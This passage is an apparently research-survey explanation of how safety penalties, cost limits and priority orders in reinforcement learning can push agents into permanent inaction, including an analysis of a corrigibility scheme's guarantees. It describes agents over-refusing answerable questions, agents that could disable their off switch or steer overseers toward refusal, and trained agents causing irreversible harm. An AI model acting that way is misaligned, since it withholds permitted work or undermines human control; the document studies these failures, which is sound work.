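They tested this on text-based adventure games in which people had labelled unethical acts. A language model chose the actions, and five smaller models acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the model without oversight had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54.0. With α = 0.1, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent and the reward to 49.0. Always choosing the action with the fewest violations earned a reward of 35.0.

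This rule prevents permanent inaction as long as α is above zero. If the weight rises so high that the agent always takes the baseline action, the losses stop and the weight falls until the agent starts acting again. At α = 0 the weight could never fall, and enough harmful steps would leave the agent permanently inactive. Avoiding this means accepting a steady rate of harm, and Overman and Bayati caution that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

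## Do cost limits or strict priority for safety avoid the problem?

With a penalty, the agent weighs harm against reward, and beyond the inaction threshold the harm outweighs the reward. A designer can avoid this weighing by treating harm and reward separately. One option is to cap the total harm the agent may cause and let it maximise reward under that cap. Another is to rank safety above the task, so that the task decides only between equally safe options.

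Researchers call the capped version a constrained Markov decision process. In the form used by Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the environment produces a cost cₜ alongside each reward. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward among the policies that satisfy

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ L

where L is the limit. The size of the reward has no effect on which policies are within the limit. In the one-task example, let the cost be the 0.1 per step that the agent previously paid as a penalty, again starting at step 0.

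### Three ways of counting cost

A limit can apply to the discounted cost, the average cost per step or the undiscounted total. The table shows what each kind of limit permits for the harmless task, the serious accident and the leaking tank, which incurs a cost of 1,000 after τ steps.

| Limit | Harmless change, 0.1 per step | Accident, 50 once | Leak, 1,000 after τ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost at most 10 | Yes, if γ is at most 0.99 | No | Yes, if γ^τ is at most 0.01 |
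| Average cost at most 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total cost at most 10 | No | No | No |

A fixed limit on discounted cost brings back the inaction threshold. At γ = 0.999 the task costs 100 in total, so a limit of 10 rules it out even if the reward is ten million. The same limit permits the leak if it comes at least 459 steps later at γ = 0.99, or at least 44 steps later at γ = 0.9. An agent would then fill the tank for a reward of 0.01 points, because it gains nothing by staying further below the limit.

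The designer could raise the limit with the horizon, to 0.1/(1−γ), so that the task is always permissible. But this limit reaches 50 at γ = 0.998, and at that γ or higher it also permits the accident.

A limit of 0.1 on average cost permits the task at every horizon. It also permits any one-off harm, because a one-off harm does not change the long-run average. Yet it can stop useful work. If a new task arrives at every step and each completed task permanently adds 0.1 to the cost per step, the agent can do one task and must then do nothing for ever.

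With no end date, a limit on the total undiscounted cost forbids every permanent change, since even the smallest ongoing cost adds up to infinity. With a fixed end date, the agent can still act late. If the change costs 0.1 per step and the limit is 10, the agent can do the task only in the last 100 steps, whether there are 1,000 steps or a million. *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) studies how finite-horizon problems approach the infinite-horizon one under discounted and average costs. Under the total cost limit in this example, the first permitted step moves later as the horizon grows, and with no end date the agent can never act.

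If every useful action has some cost, a zero limit on discounted or total cost leaves only inaction, even if γ = 0 and the cost lasts a single step. A zero limit on average cost also seems cautious, but it permits the accident while forbidding the harmless change.

### Lotteries and delays

An agent can meet a limit on expected cost by choosing at random whether to do the task. At γ = 0.999 the task costs 100, so under a limit of 10 the agent can do it with probability 0.1 and otherwise do nothing for ever, which gives an expected reward of 1.

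Optimal policies for constrained problems often involve randomising. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, some optimal policy follows a fixed random rule that uses at most M more actions than a rule without randomness. *Constrained Average Cost Markov Decision Chains* (Sennott, 1993) proves a similar result for one limit on average cost, where the agent mixes two policies that differ in at most one state. In the one-task example, a fixed rule that does the task with probability of about 0.00011 at each step has an expected discounted cost of exactly 10 and an average delay of 9,000 steps.

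The agent can also meet the limit without gambling, by waiting. A change made k steps from now has a discounted cost of 100 · 0.999ᵏ, which falls to 10 after 2,302 steps. If the agent keeps to this plan, it does the task at step 2,302. But if it reapplies the limit at that step, the task again costs 100, so it plans to wait another 2,302 steps. It then never acts, even though acting on schedule would meet the original limit.

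### How a limit relates to a penalty weight

A standard way to solve constrained problems turns the limit back into a penalty. The designer multiplies the amount by which the cost exceeds L by a number m, the Lagrange multiplier, and looks for

max over policies, min over m ≥ 0, of [expected reward − m · (expected cost − L)]

If m is fixed, the term mL is the same for every policy, so policies differ only in their reward minus a weighted cost. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) make this point in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which is about training agents to withstand disturbed observations. They show that methods with a fixed penalty weight are constrained methods with a fixed multiplier, and propose raising the multiplier while the agent violates the constraint and lowering it while the agent satisfies it.

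In the one-task example, setting the multiplier m to 1 restores the original penalty. At γ = 0.999, the agent does the task if m is below 0.1, which exceeds the limit of 10, and does nothing if m is above 0.1, which leaves the limit unused. A rule that updates m therefore pushes it towards 0.1 from both sides. At m = 0.1 the agent is indifferent between doing the task and doing nothing, and only the limit selects the 10 per cent lottery. At γ = 0.9 the task's cost is only 1, below the limit, so m falls to zero and cost no longer affects the agent's choice.

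This matters when the agent can also do the job carelessly, for a reward of 10.5 and a cost of 0.12 per step. At γ = 0.9, the careful method costs 1 in total and the careless one 1.2. If the limit is 1.2 or more, the agent is careless. At a limit of 1.1, it chooses between the two methods with equal probability, and at 0.5 it does the same between careful work and inaction. It is always careful only if the limit is exactly 1, and the designer would have to raise that limit to 10 at γ = 0.99.

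Hazra and colleagues apply the penalty mainly to costs above the limit. They prove, under a standard condition on the constrained problem, that any penalty factor at least as large as the optimal multiplier then leads to a solution of that problem. In the example at γ = 0.999, penalising only the excess gives the same 10 per cent lottery whether the factor is 0.2 or 200, whereas an ordinary penalty at either factor gives inaction. Their method also gives a small bonus for staying below the limit. They make the bonus level off because one that kept growing could make the agent too cautious to reach its goal.

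### Haviv's example

The agent that kept waiting 2,302 steps had a plan that it later abandoned. Under Bellman's principle this should not happen, because the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from the state the agent has reached. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed that when a problem limits expected long-run frequencies, its only optimal policy can violate this principle.

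A similar calculation shows why. A fair coin flip sends the agent permanently to one of two workshops. In the first, the agent can work, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.2 per step, or idle, with no reward or cost. In the second, reward and cost are always zero. The limit on expected average cost is 0.1.

Before the toss, the best plan is to work all the time if the coin leads to the first workshop. The plan's expected average cost is half of 0.2, which equals the limit of 0.1. Once the agent is in the first workshop, the same plan costs 0.2, twice the limit, so an agent that applies the limit again must idle half the time.

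*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2012) restores a form of the principle by changing the limit at later states. Here the first workshop would get a limit of 0.2 and the second a limit of 0, so the agent would carry out its original plan. But suppose an agent has a one-in-fifty chance of entering a world where it could cause a disaster with a cost of 5 per step. A plan to cause the disaster there would still meet the limit of 0.1 on average, and the agent's limit in that world would then be 5, which allows the disaster.

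Haviv's own remedy is to apply the limit to each course of events separately. Ross and Varadarajan (1991) study such a limit, under which the average cost must stay below a given value with probability one. The agent would then plan from the start to work half the time in the first workshop. It could not cause the disaster, however unlikely the opportunity was, but it could still cause one-off harm.

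*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) considers "uniform feasibility" for discounted costs, a constraint that applies to every state, not only the first. If a limit of 10 must hold from every state that the agent's plan can reach, then at γ = 0.999 it also rules out the lottery and the delay, because the changed state alone has a discounted cost of 100. The agent's plans are then consistent, and it does nothing for ever.

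### When safety always comes first

Under strict priority, or lexicographic order, the agent keeps only the policies with the best safety score, then chooses among them by task reward. It acts as if the penalty weight λ were infinite.

In the one-task example, doing the task has a safety score of −0.1/(1−γ) and inaction has a score of 0, so strict priority for safety makes inaction best at every γ, including γ = 0. Inaction is still best if the penalty applies only once, because −0.1 is below 0, or if the change fades after a step. Strict priority makes any unavoidable safety penalty outrank the task at every horizon, whereas under Blackwell optimality a running penalty does so only as γ approaches 1.

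Uncertainty makes inaction harder to avoid. If the task carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident with a penalty of 50, its safety score is −0.00005, which is enough to rule it out. An error in the safety measure can also rule out the task. When a neural network estimates the scores, two options will seldom tie exactly, so the task reward may never affect the choice.

Strict priority works well if the agent can do the task with a perfect safety score. Massiani and colleagues study such a case, in which only failure counts against the agent and it can work forever without failing. The designer can also create ties by ranking policies by their average safety cost, but then causing the accident ties with doing nothing, and the agent causes it for a reward of 10.

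### Allowing some slack

A less strict priority order lets the agent give up a little of the higher-ranked score to improve the lower-ranked one. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib used this kind of slack in 2015 for decision processes with ranked objectives. If safety comes first and the best safety score is 0, a slack of 10 permits every plan whose safety penalty is at most 10. This is equivalent to the discounted limit and has the same threshold at γ = 0.99.

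The designer can also give the task priority over avoiding side effects. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein that learns a separate penalty for side effects and minimises it while staying close to the best policy for the task. This rules out inaction as long as the loss in task value that the method allows is smaller than the value of the task.

In the earlier example, the careful method is worth 10 and the careless method 10.5. With a slack of 0.5 on the whole plan, the agent may give up half a point of reward to reduce side effects, so it chooses the careful method. This works at every γ. However, if the only way to do the task causes a catastrophe, the agent causes it, because it puts reward ahead of reducing side effects.

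The result changes if the slack applies to each action. An action is then allowed if it loses no more than the slack compared with the best action, assuming the agent acts optimally for the task afterwards. Waiting for one step loses 10.5(1−γ), since the agent could still do the careless job at the next step.

| γ | Slack needed for the careful method | Slack at which waiting is permissible |
|---|---|---|
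| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.0105 |

Even with the task ranked first, a long horizon can lead to permanent inaction. At γ = 0.9, a slack of 0.7 makes the agent use the careful method at once. At γ = 0.99, any slack that permits the careful method also permits waiting, which has no side effects, so the agent waits at every step and never does the job. The behaviour changes at γ = 1 − 0.5/10.5, or about 0.952.

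### Five scores in a fixed order

The most detailed recent proposal of this type concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five scores, ranked by priority.

| Score | What it rewards or penalises | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | −1 to 1 |
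| Switch access | Any change in whether the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Impact | Average change in a set of auxiliary scores, compared with a no-op | −1 to 0 |
| Task | Usefulness to people | −B to B |

The impact score is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe the whole state. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Nayebi says the scores are ranked because an unbounded task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The proposal therefore bounds the task score by B.

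The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. Three conditions keep the weights far enough apart for the sum to act like a strict order in a game with one round:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|) · α₅

The third condition covers every case only if c is the smallest impact the measure can register. With B = 1 and c = −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. With B = 10 and c = −0.1, as in the one-task example, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅.

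Nayebi's first theorem covers the one-round game, in which the agent can act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off. Every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has an impact score of 0. It maximises the task score only after meeting these requirements. Nayebi proves this by taking a policy that sometimes violates one of the requirements, correcting only that behaviour and comparing the worst cases. For instance, avoiding an impact gains at least |c|α₄ and loses at most 2Bα₅ in task value, so the third condition makes avoidance better.

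This step assumes that the agent has some truthful message that brings the impact to zero. If the proposed action itself has an impact, the agent may be able to avoid that impact only by getting the person to refuse. If a refusal leaves the auxiliary scores unchanged, the agent does best by choosing true statements that discourage approval, even when the task is useful and harmless.

### Proposing to do nothing

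The no-op serves only as a comparison in the one-round game, and the agent cannot choose it. Designers can include it among the actions in the many-round version, so the agent can propose to do nothing and wait for approval.

If the overseer approves, this proposal gets the highest possible score on all four safety measures. Deference is +1 because the agent waited, and truthfulness is +1 if it says something true or nothing. The off switch and the auxiliary scores are the same as after a no-op, so the other two measures are 0. An agent that makes this proposal in every round gets the highest possible safety scores at every discount factor, and a useful action can at best match them.

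Whether the agent can do useful work therefore depends on which changes the auxiliary scores leave out. Nayebi's example scores measure whether the environment could switch the agent off and whether the agent's values and weights are unchanged. Making an omelette or breaking a vase affects neither score, so the agent can do both. If the designer adds a score for whether household objects are intact and counts eggs among them, the agent can no longer break the vase, but it can't make the omelette either.

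Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds favours the no-op in a second way. A "control meter" tracks how much human oversight has eroded, and each action raises it by a risk value the designer sets. The agent may not choose an action expected to raise the meter more than a no-op would. In the proof, a no-op adds no risk, so any action with positive risk, however small, breaks the rule while the meter is below its maximum.

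Permanent inaction can also count as beneficial. Nayebi calls a pair of human and agent policies net-beneficial if people do at least as well as they would after an immediate shutdown. If an idle agent is worth the same as one that is off, its net benefit is 0, which meets this definition.

The February 2026 version offers two ways to handle very small impacts. One rounds every impact up to a multiple of a fixed step, which makes a tiny harmless change count as much as a full step. The other ignores impacts below a threshold τ, which is a form of slack. Since the baseline resets every round, the agent can use this slack repeatedly. At τ = 0.05, it could not make a change of 0.1 in one action, but it could make two changes of 0.05. Over a thousand rounds, it could make a thousand such changes.

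### Why the multi-round theorem needs a very short horizon

The theorem for many rounds has to rule out breaking a rule now for the sake of higher scores later. Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the least that the agent gains within a round by deferring, telling the truth and avoiding impact. Nayebi assumes that each margin satisfies

Δ > 2B_max · γ/(1−γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅

The right-hand side is the most that all later rounds together could change. The assumption is still in the February 2026 version, and a short calculation shows how restrictive it is. The third margin is

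Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅

Because |c| is at most 1, this margin is less than α₄. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The assumption therefore requires

α₄ > 8α₄ · γ/(1−γ)

which holds only if γ is below 1/9, whatever the weights. The effective horizon is then less than 1.125 steps. If the measure can register impacts as small as 0.1, the same calculation gives γ below 1/81.

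Adding the first margin tightens the result slightly. For Δ₁ to exceed the required amount, α₁ must exceed α₃ + α₄/2 by more than half the required amount. B_max is then more than five times the required amount, so γ must be below 1/11. Weights close enough to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 allow γ to be arbitrarily close to 1/11.

Nayebi's appendix gives a looser bound of 1/3 for c = −1. It compares how quickly Δ₃ and the right-hand side grow as the designer raises α₄. But α₄ has to stay below α₁, α₂ and α₃, so they must eventually rise too, and B_max grows at least four times as fast as the comparison allows for.

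For larger γ, the appendix suggests reward clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. Clipping only the task reward does not help, because the bound of 1/9 holds even when B is 0. If the designer clips the whole reward per round to between −M and M, no margin can exceed 2M. The right-hand side becomes 2M · γ/(1−γ), so γ still has to be below 1/2.

An agent with a longer horizon does not necessarily misbehave, because the assumption is sufficient but may not be necessary. But the priority order can fail with the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Suppose an action with an impact of 1 lets the agent earn a task score of 1 in every later round. The impact subtracts 3 from the agent's total once, while the later rewards add γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9. The agent takes the action at any γ above 0.75, even though the task is supposed to have the lowest priority.

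Deference can fail too, because an agent that expects to be shut down in the next round can gain by disabling its switch if rounds after a shutdown score 0. With the same weights, disabling the switch scores up to 22 less than waiting, but each later round in which the agent waits and tells the truth scores 11, so disabling it is better at any γ above 2/3. Raising α₁ barely moves this cutoff, because it increases both the score lost by disobeying once and the score gained by appearing to defer in every later round.

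The guarantee also weakens quickly when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. Nayebi's bound on the chance of any violation is zero when there is no error, but it multiplies any error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. At γ = 0.09, which is within the permitted range, this factor is about 2.8 billion after ten rounds.

The first version of the paper lists the fixed gaps between weights as a limitation and suggests enlarging them as γ approaches 1. Larger gaps cannot satisfy the theorem's assumption, since the bound of 1/9 applies to all weights, but they can stop a stream of task reward from outweighing a single impact if α₄ grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999 and B = 1, a task score of 1 per round could never outweigh an impact of 0.1 if α₄ were more than 10,000 times α₅. The same weight applies to harmless changes of that size, so the agent would also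 refuse any harmless task that requires one.

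## Do trained agents fall into inaction?

The calculations so far concern the best policy under a given objective. Training only approximates that policy, so a trained agent can become idle for reasons these calculations don't cover. An agent may be idle for one of three reasons.

- **Optimal inaction:** doing nothing really does score highest under the objective. The horizon effect is one case of this.
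- **Failed exploration:** a better policy exists, but early penalties deter the agent from trying the actions that would reveal it.
- **Distorted updates:** the training algorithm changes the size or effect of the penalty, so the agent learns something other than what the objective rewards.

When a trained agent does nothing, a designer can check whether the training or the objective is at fault by scoring a working policy and the inaction policy under the training objective. If the working policy scores higher, the training is at fault. If inaction scores higher, the objective favours it, and repeating the comparison at a smaller discount factor γ shows whether the horizon is responsible.

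### A penalty with no reward to offset it

The clearest case of optimal inaction comes from *RLVP*, which trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The experiment compared five training signals, with three runs each and everything else fixed. The penalty-only signal penalised each proof step that caused an error and gave no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to about zero in every run with this signal.

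Without a reward, an attempt can only lose points, so the best policy is to attempt nothing, whatever γ or the horizon is.

When the signal combined the penalty with a credit for good steps, two runs still collapsed and the third reached 100 per cent success. All three runs had the same objective, so the objective alone can't explain the difference. None of the runs with the three penalty-free signals collapsed.

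The main remedy in *RLVP* is to keep rewarding the outcome, so that the penalty only affects how the agent gets there. The full method also gives credits for following the rules, adds a few scripted demonstrations, and phases out the penalties and credits once the agent complies. On system-administration and customer-service tasks, it achieved a high success rate with almost no violations over five runs. On a harder benchmark of real shell commands, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The agent wasn't passive, but it completed only about 10 per cent of the tasks, much like the agent without a penalty. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that usually succeed.

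The choice of rules also affects whether an agent stops acting. In simulated airline customer service, general rules, such as confirming before a risky call, made the agent stop placing those calls within a few training iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own policy did not have this effect, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

A language model that may decline to answer can have a similar problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse questions that have no answer. When there was no penalty for refusing answerable questions, the model refused far too many of them. A penalty of 0.5 for such refusals restored many of the answers, and a penalty of 1 restored more. The original objective was probably at fault, since it let the model refuse without penalty whenever it was unsure.

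### When early penalties stop the agent exploring

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents to cross a grid-world island without stepping into the water, where they would receive a heavy penalty and the episode would end. The ordinary agent soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. The environment has no action for staying still, so this was as close as the agent could get to doing nothing.

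Another agent with the same rewards also observed its distance from the nearest water, and it learned to reach the goal, so inaction was not optimal. Without this information, the first agent had learned to predict low returns everywhere, including in safe cells.

Mani and colleagues also trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it. Each drop has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, and the training method is designed to keep the expected cost below a limit. Lower limits led to fewer drops but worse performance on the task. At a limit of 0.01, the hand didn't move at all. They call this a local optimum, meaning that it is better than any slightly different behaviour but not the best overall. They attribute it to heavy penalties early in training.

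This explanation is less certain for the pen than for the island. A limit of 0.01 allows about one drop in a hundred episodes. If no policy can turn the pen that reliably, staying still may be the best behaviour the limit allows.

Their remedy is to give the agent a learned estimate of how many steps away failure is. With a limit of 0.1 on the pen task, this raised the average return from 4,154 to 7,176 and reduced failures during training from 6,667 to 4,797. On a driving task, the success rate rose from 9 to 47 per cent while the total cost fell. These gains in both reward and safety are what one would expect if the agents had previously overestimated the danger.

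In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always has a cost of 4. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The cost must average no more than 5 over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, which rules out the short route.

Inaction isn't optimal here. The agent loses 1 at each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal. Ignoring a bonus of 1 in one corner, it gets a return of at least −16 if it reaches the goal and −32 if it never does. Discounting hardly changes this, because γ is 0.9999 and episodes last at most 100 steps.

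Even so, a standard risk-averse agent often failed to find the long route and could get stuck taking neither route. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

| Chance of a guard | Standard risk-averse agent | With optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 8 |

The standard agent was less successful when the guard appeared less often, although the best route stayed the same. The guard is present in all of the worst 5 per cent of short-route episodes at either probability. Ten runs are a small sample, but the pattern points to a problem with learning rather than with the objective. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the agent explored too little and overestimated the cost of the long route. Their remedy keeps the reward and the cost limit unchanged, but during training the agent chooses actions as if uncertain rewards will be high and uncertain costs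 low.

Exploration can also fail because the agent never tries a necessary step. In another test from *RLVP*, a model had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. Training on rewards alone never succeeded, because the model never read the access file and so never earned credit for it. After a single scripted demonstration, the model succeeded on every new task.

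In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found a collapse that looks optimal at first. They trained a small language model on logic puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of P for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above P/(1+P), which is 50 per cent at P = 1 and about 95 per cent at P = 20.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | What the model learned to do |
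|---|---|
| 0 | Answer almost everything, with about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Decline 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, with under 2% wrong |
| 10 | Decline 97% of easy puzzles early in training, then only about 10% |
| 20 | Decline everything |

Declining every puzzle scores 0 at any penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 10 and graded it with a penalty of 20, it scored about 0.56 per puzzle. The model trained with a penalty of 20 had therefore missed a better policy. This comparison leaves out a separate penalty for badly formatted answers, but including it would change the conclusion only if such answers were fairly common. The result doesn't show whether the model explored too little or the training updates kept it from learning the better policy.

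### When the training update changes the penalty

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can get stuck in this way. Suppose a model answers a question with probability p and otherwise declines. The effect of the reward on this choice contains the factor p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Once the model rarely answers, the reward does little to change its behaviour.

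Designers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. This does not prevent the collapse, because the pull contains the same factor and fades at the same time.

Che and colleagues prove that this mechanism can drive a model towards declining every question under certain conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, and declining must be one of the actions the model learns to choose. Its decisions must also depend on a shared, bounded signal, so that penalties on hard questions also reduce the answer rate on easy ones. Average reward rises towards 0 during the collapse, so the training curve looks like an improvement.

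In one set of experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten updates to stop answering questions that it could still solve. Inaction was not optimal, because the model could have earned points by answering those questions and declining the rest. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually recovered.

To fix this, they have the model always answer and state its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and the designer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. With this method, the model answered more questions, was more accurate and estimated its confidence better.

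Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can also change the size of the penalty. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When only one of G responses gives an answer and the rest decline, that answer's adjusted reward is √(G−1) if it is correct and −√(G−1) if it is wrong, whatever penalty the designer chose.

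Che and colleagues show that, when answers are this rare, training treats every penalty as if it were 1. The model learns to answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. At a penalty of 4.5, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 82 per cent, so it answers when it should decline if that chance is between 50 and 82 per cent. It still learns to decline below 50 per cent.

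The same normalisation can make a tool-using agent reckless. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tasks with harmless requests. About 12 per cent of episodes contain a hidden hazard that makes acting directly likely to cause irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of some data. Checking first would usually prevent the damage, but it lowers the reward somewhat. The table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes in which each agent caused harm.

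| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

Suppose that 31 episodes in a group of 32 succeed with equal rewards and one ends in catastrophe. After normalisation, the catastrophic episode receives −√31, or about −5.6, whether the original penalty was 1 or 1,000. Dong and colleagues show that, in a mixed group, an episode with a check still ranks below one in which the agent skipped the check and no catastrophe followed. In groups without a catastrophe, increasing the penalty has no effect, and training still favours skipping the check.

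With the original penalties, acting directly was optimal on average, because Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which it beat the best safe approach by 0.03 to 0.30. The larger penalties should have reversed this in many tasks. For a typical 8 per cent chance of catastrophe and a penalty of 0.7, multiplying the penalty by 8 adds 0.08 × 7 × 0.7, or about 0.39, to the expected loss from acting directly. Checking then has the higher average reward, but the agents still caused harm in at least 94 per cent of hazardous episodes. The distorted update is the likely reason. The untrained models also seldom checked, so a lack of exploration may have contributed.

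TAP keeps the normalisation but then gives exponentially more weight to the worst episodes in each group. It reduced harm in all three models, and they still completed 94 to 99 per cent of tasks when there was no hazard, so the improvement didn't come from doing nothing. All three still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous episodes.

### Penalties described only in a prompt

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told language models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, but didn't train them on it. The models could answer or decline. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, they kept answering almost every question.

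The ten models abstained far too rarely. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99 per cent confidence, but the models' average stated confidence at high penalties ranged from 51 to 94 per cent. Their losses relative to the best policy for their stated confidence also generally grew as the penalty rose.

At penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Wang and colleagues also applied the P/(1+P) rule to each model's stated confidence. This improved every score, but because the models were overconfident, all of them stayed below 0, the score for declining every question.

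Mohamadi and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven models, which typically declined fewer than 1 per cent of questions despite warnings of penalties up to 100. Their own small model, however, learned to decline once the penalty was part of its training. The ten models in Wang and colleagues' results for Humanity's Last Exam date from 2025, so newer models may respond better to such warnings.

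### Why short episodes hide the horizon effect

None of these experiments varied the discount factor or the length of an episode to see whether a longer horizon causes inaction.

| Experiment | What changed between runs | Likely cause of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *RLVP*, theorem proving | Training signal | Optimal inaction at every γ with a penalty alone |
| *Abstain-R1* | Penalty for wrong refusals | Probably optimal inaction |
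| Mani and colleagues | Safety information, cost limit | Failed exploration, less certain for the pen |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Chance of a guard, exploration method | Failed exploration |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Penalty for wrong answers | Failed exploration or a distorted update |
| Che and colleagues | Training method | Distorted update |
| Dong and colleagues | Penalty size, training method | Distorted update, towards recklessness |
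| Wang and colleagues | Penalty stated in the prompt | No training on the penalty |

Many of the episodes were also too short to test for an inaction threshold. The question-answering experiments involve one decision per question, SafeTask allows at most 30 turns, and the island and the maze stop after 100 steps. If the one-task example also stopped after 100 steps, the penalties at γ = 0.999 would add up to only 9.52, and doing the task would return +0.48. The task would be worth doing at every γ below 1, so even a perfect optimiser would show no inaction threshold unless the training algorithm also estimated the penalties beyond the cut-off.

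*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested discount factors (γ) of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on agents learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, with ten runs each. The discount factor had no significant effect on reward or safety violations. This doesn't contradict the theory, because an agent that balances the pole well can also avoid violations.

Approximate training can also hide the effect or produce similar behaviour for other reasons. An agent may keep working beyond the threshold because it never discovers that inaction scores better, or become idle below the threshold because it has misjudged the rewards or penalties. Neither result would refute the theory, because the theory describes the best policy.

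A more direct test would train the same agent at γ = 0.999 on two versions of the one-task example, one with a permanent change and one with a change that fades after 50 steps. Episodes would need to last several thousand steps, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell how much time is left. Inaction is the best policy in the permanent version, but doing the task in the fading version returns about +5.1. If the agent is idle only in the permanent version, and does the task there when trained at γ = 0.9, the horizon is the likely cause. If it is idle in both versions at γ = 0.999, the training has failed.
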